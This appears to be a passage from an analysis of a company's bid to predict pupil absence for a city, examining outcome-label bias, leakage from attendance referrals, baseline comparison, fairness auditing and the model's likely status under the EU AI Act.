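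The company chose unauthorised absence as the outcome to predict because every school records it. But an absence is unauthorised only if the school rejects the reason. Suppose 150 pupils in each of two schools miss more than a tenth of their days. One school demands a doctor's note, and 120 of these pupils exceed the threshold for unauthorised absence. The other accepts a phone call, and only 40 do. The model will learn that pupils at the strict school are three times as likely to have the problem. Total absence fits the city's aim better, although pupils who are ill may need a different kind of help.

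The feature list includes referrals to an attendance officer, which schools make after a pupil has missed many days. If the test data contain referrals from the year being predicted, the AUC of 0.88 is partly due to leakage. The company should remove the referrals and report the AUC again.

**Model.** The bid has no baseline, so the city asks for a comparison with a list of the 600 pupils who missed the most school last year. The company retrains its model on total absence. On held-out records, 390 of the 600 pupils the model picks miss more than a tenth of their days the next year, compared with 372 of the 600 on the list. The city has to decide whether 18 more pupils are worth the price, and whether the difference could be due to chance.

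**Fairness.** The audit used unauthorised absence as the truth, so it has to be repeated with the new outcome, including a comparison between schools.

It is less clear whether the model is legally high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and none of the examples in the Commission's *Education and vocational training* concerns predicting absence. The high-risk education uses include software that recommends a placement and level of support for pupils with special needs, but not software that monitors corridors for bullying. A model used only to offer visits might therefore fall outside them, unless the visits count as an essential public service. If schools began using the scores to place pupils in classes or programmes, the model could become high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that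 play only a minor part in decisions, but AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, such as this one.

Even if the model is high-risk, a version in use before 2 December 2027 might not have to meet Article 10 until August 2030. The city should therefore use the contract to require a statement of what the absence records measure, a test of that statement in each school, and access to case-level records for an independent auditor. The contract should also give the city the right to end it if the visits do not reduce absence.
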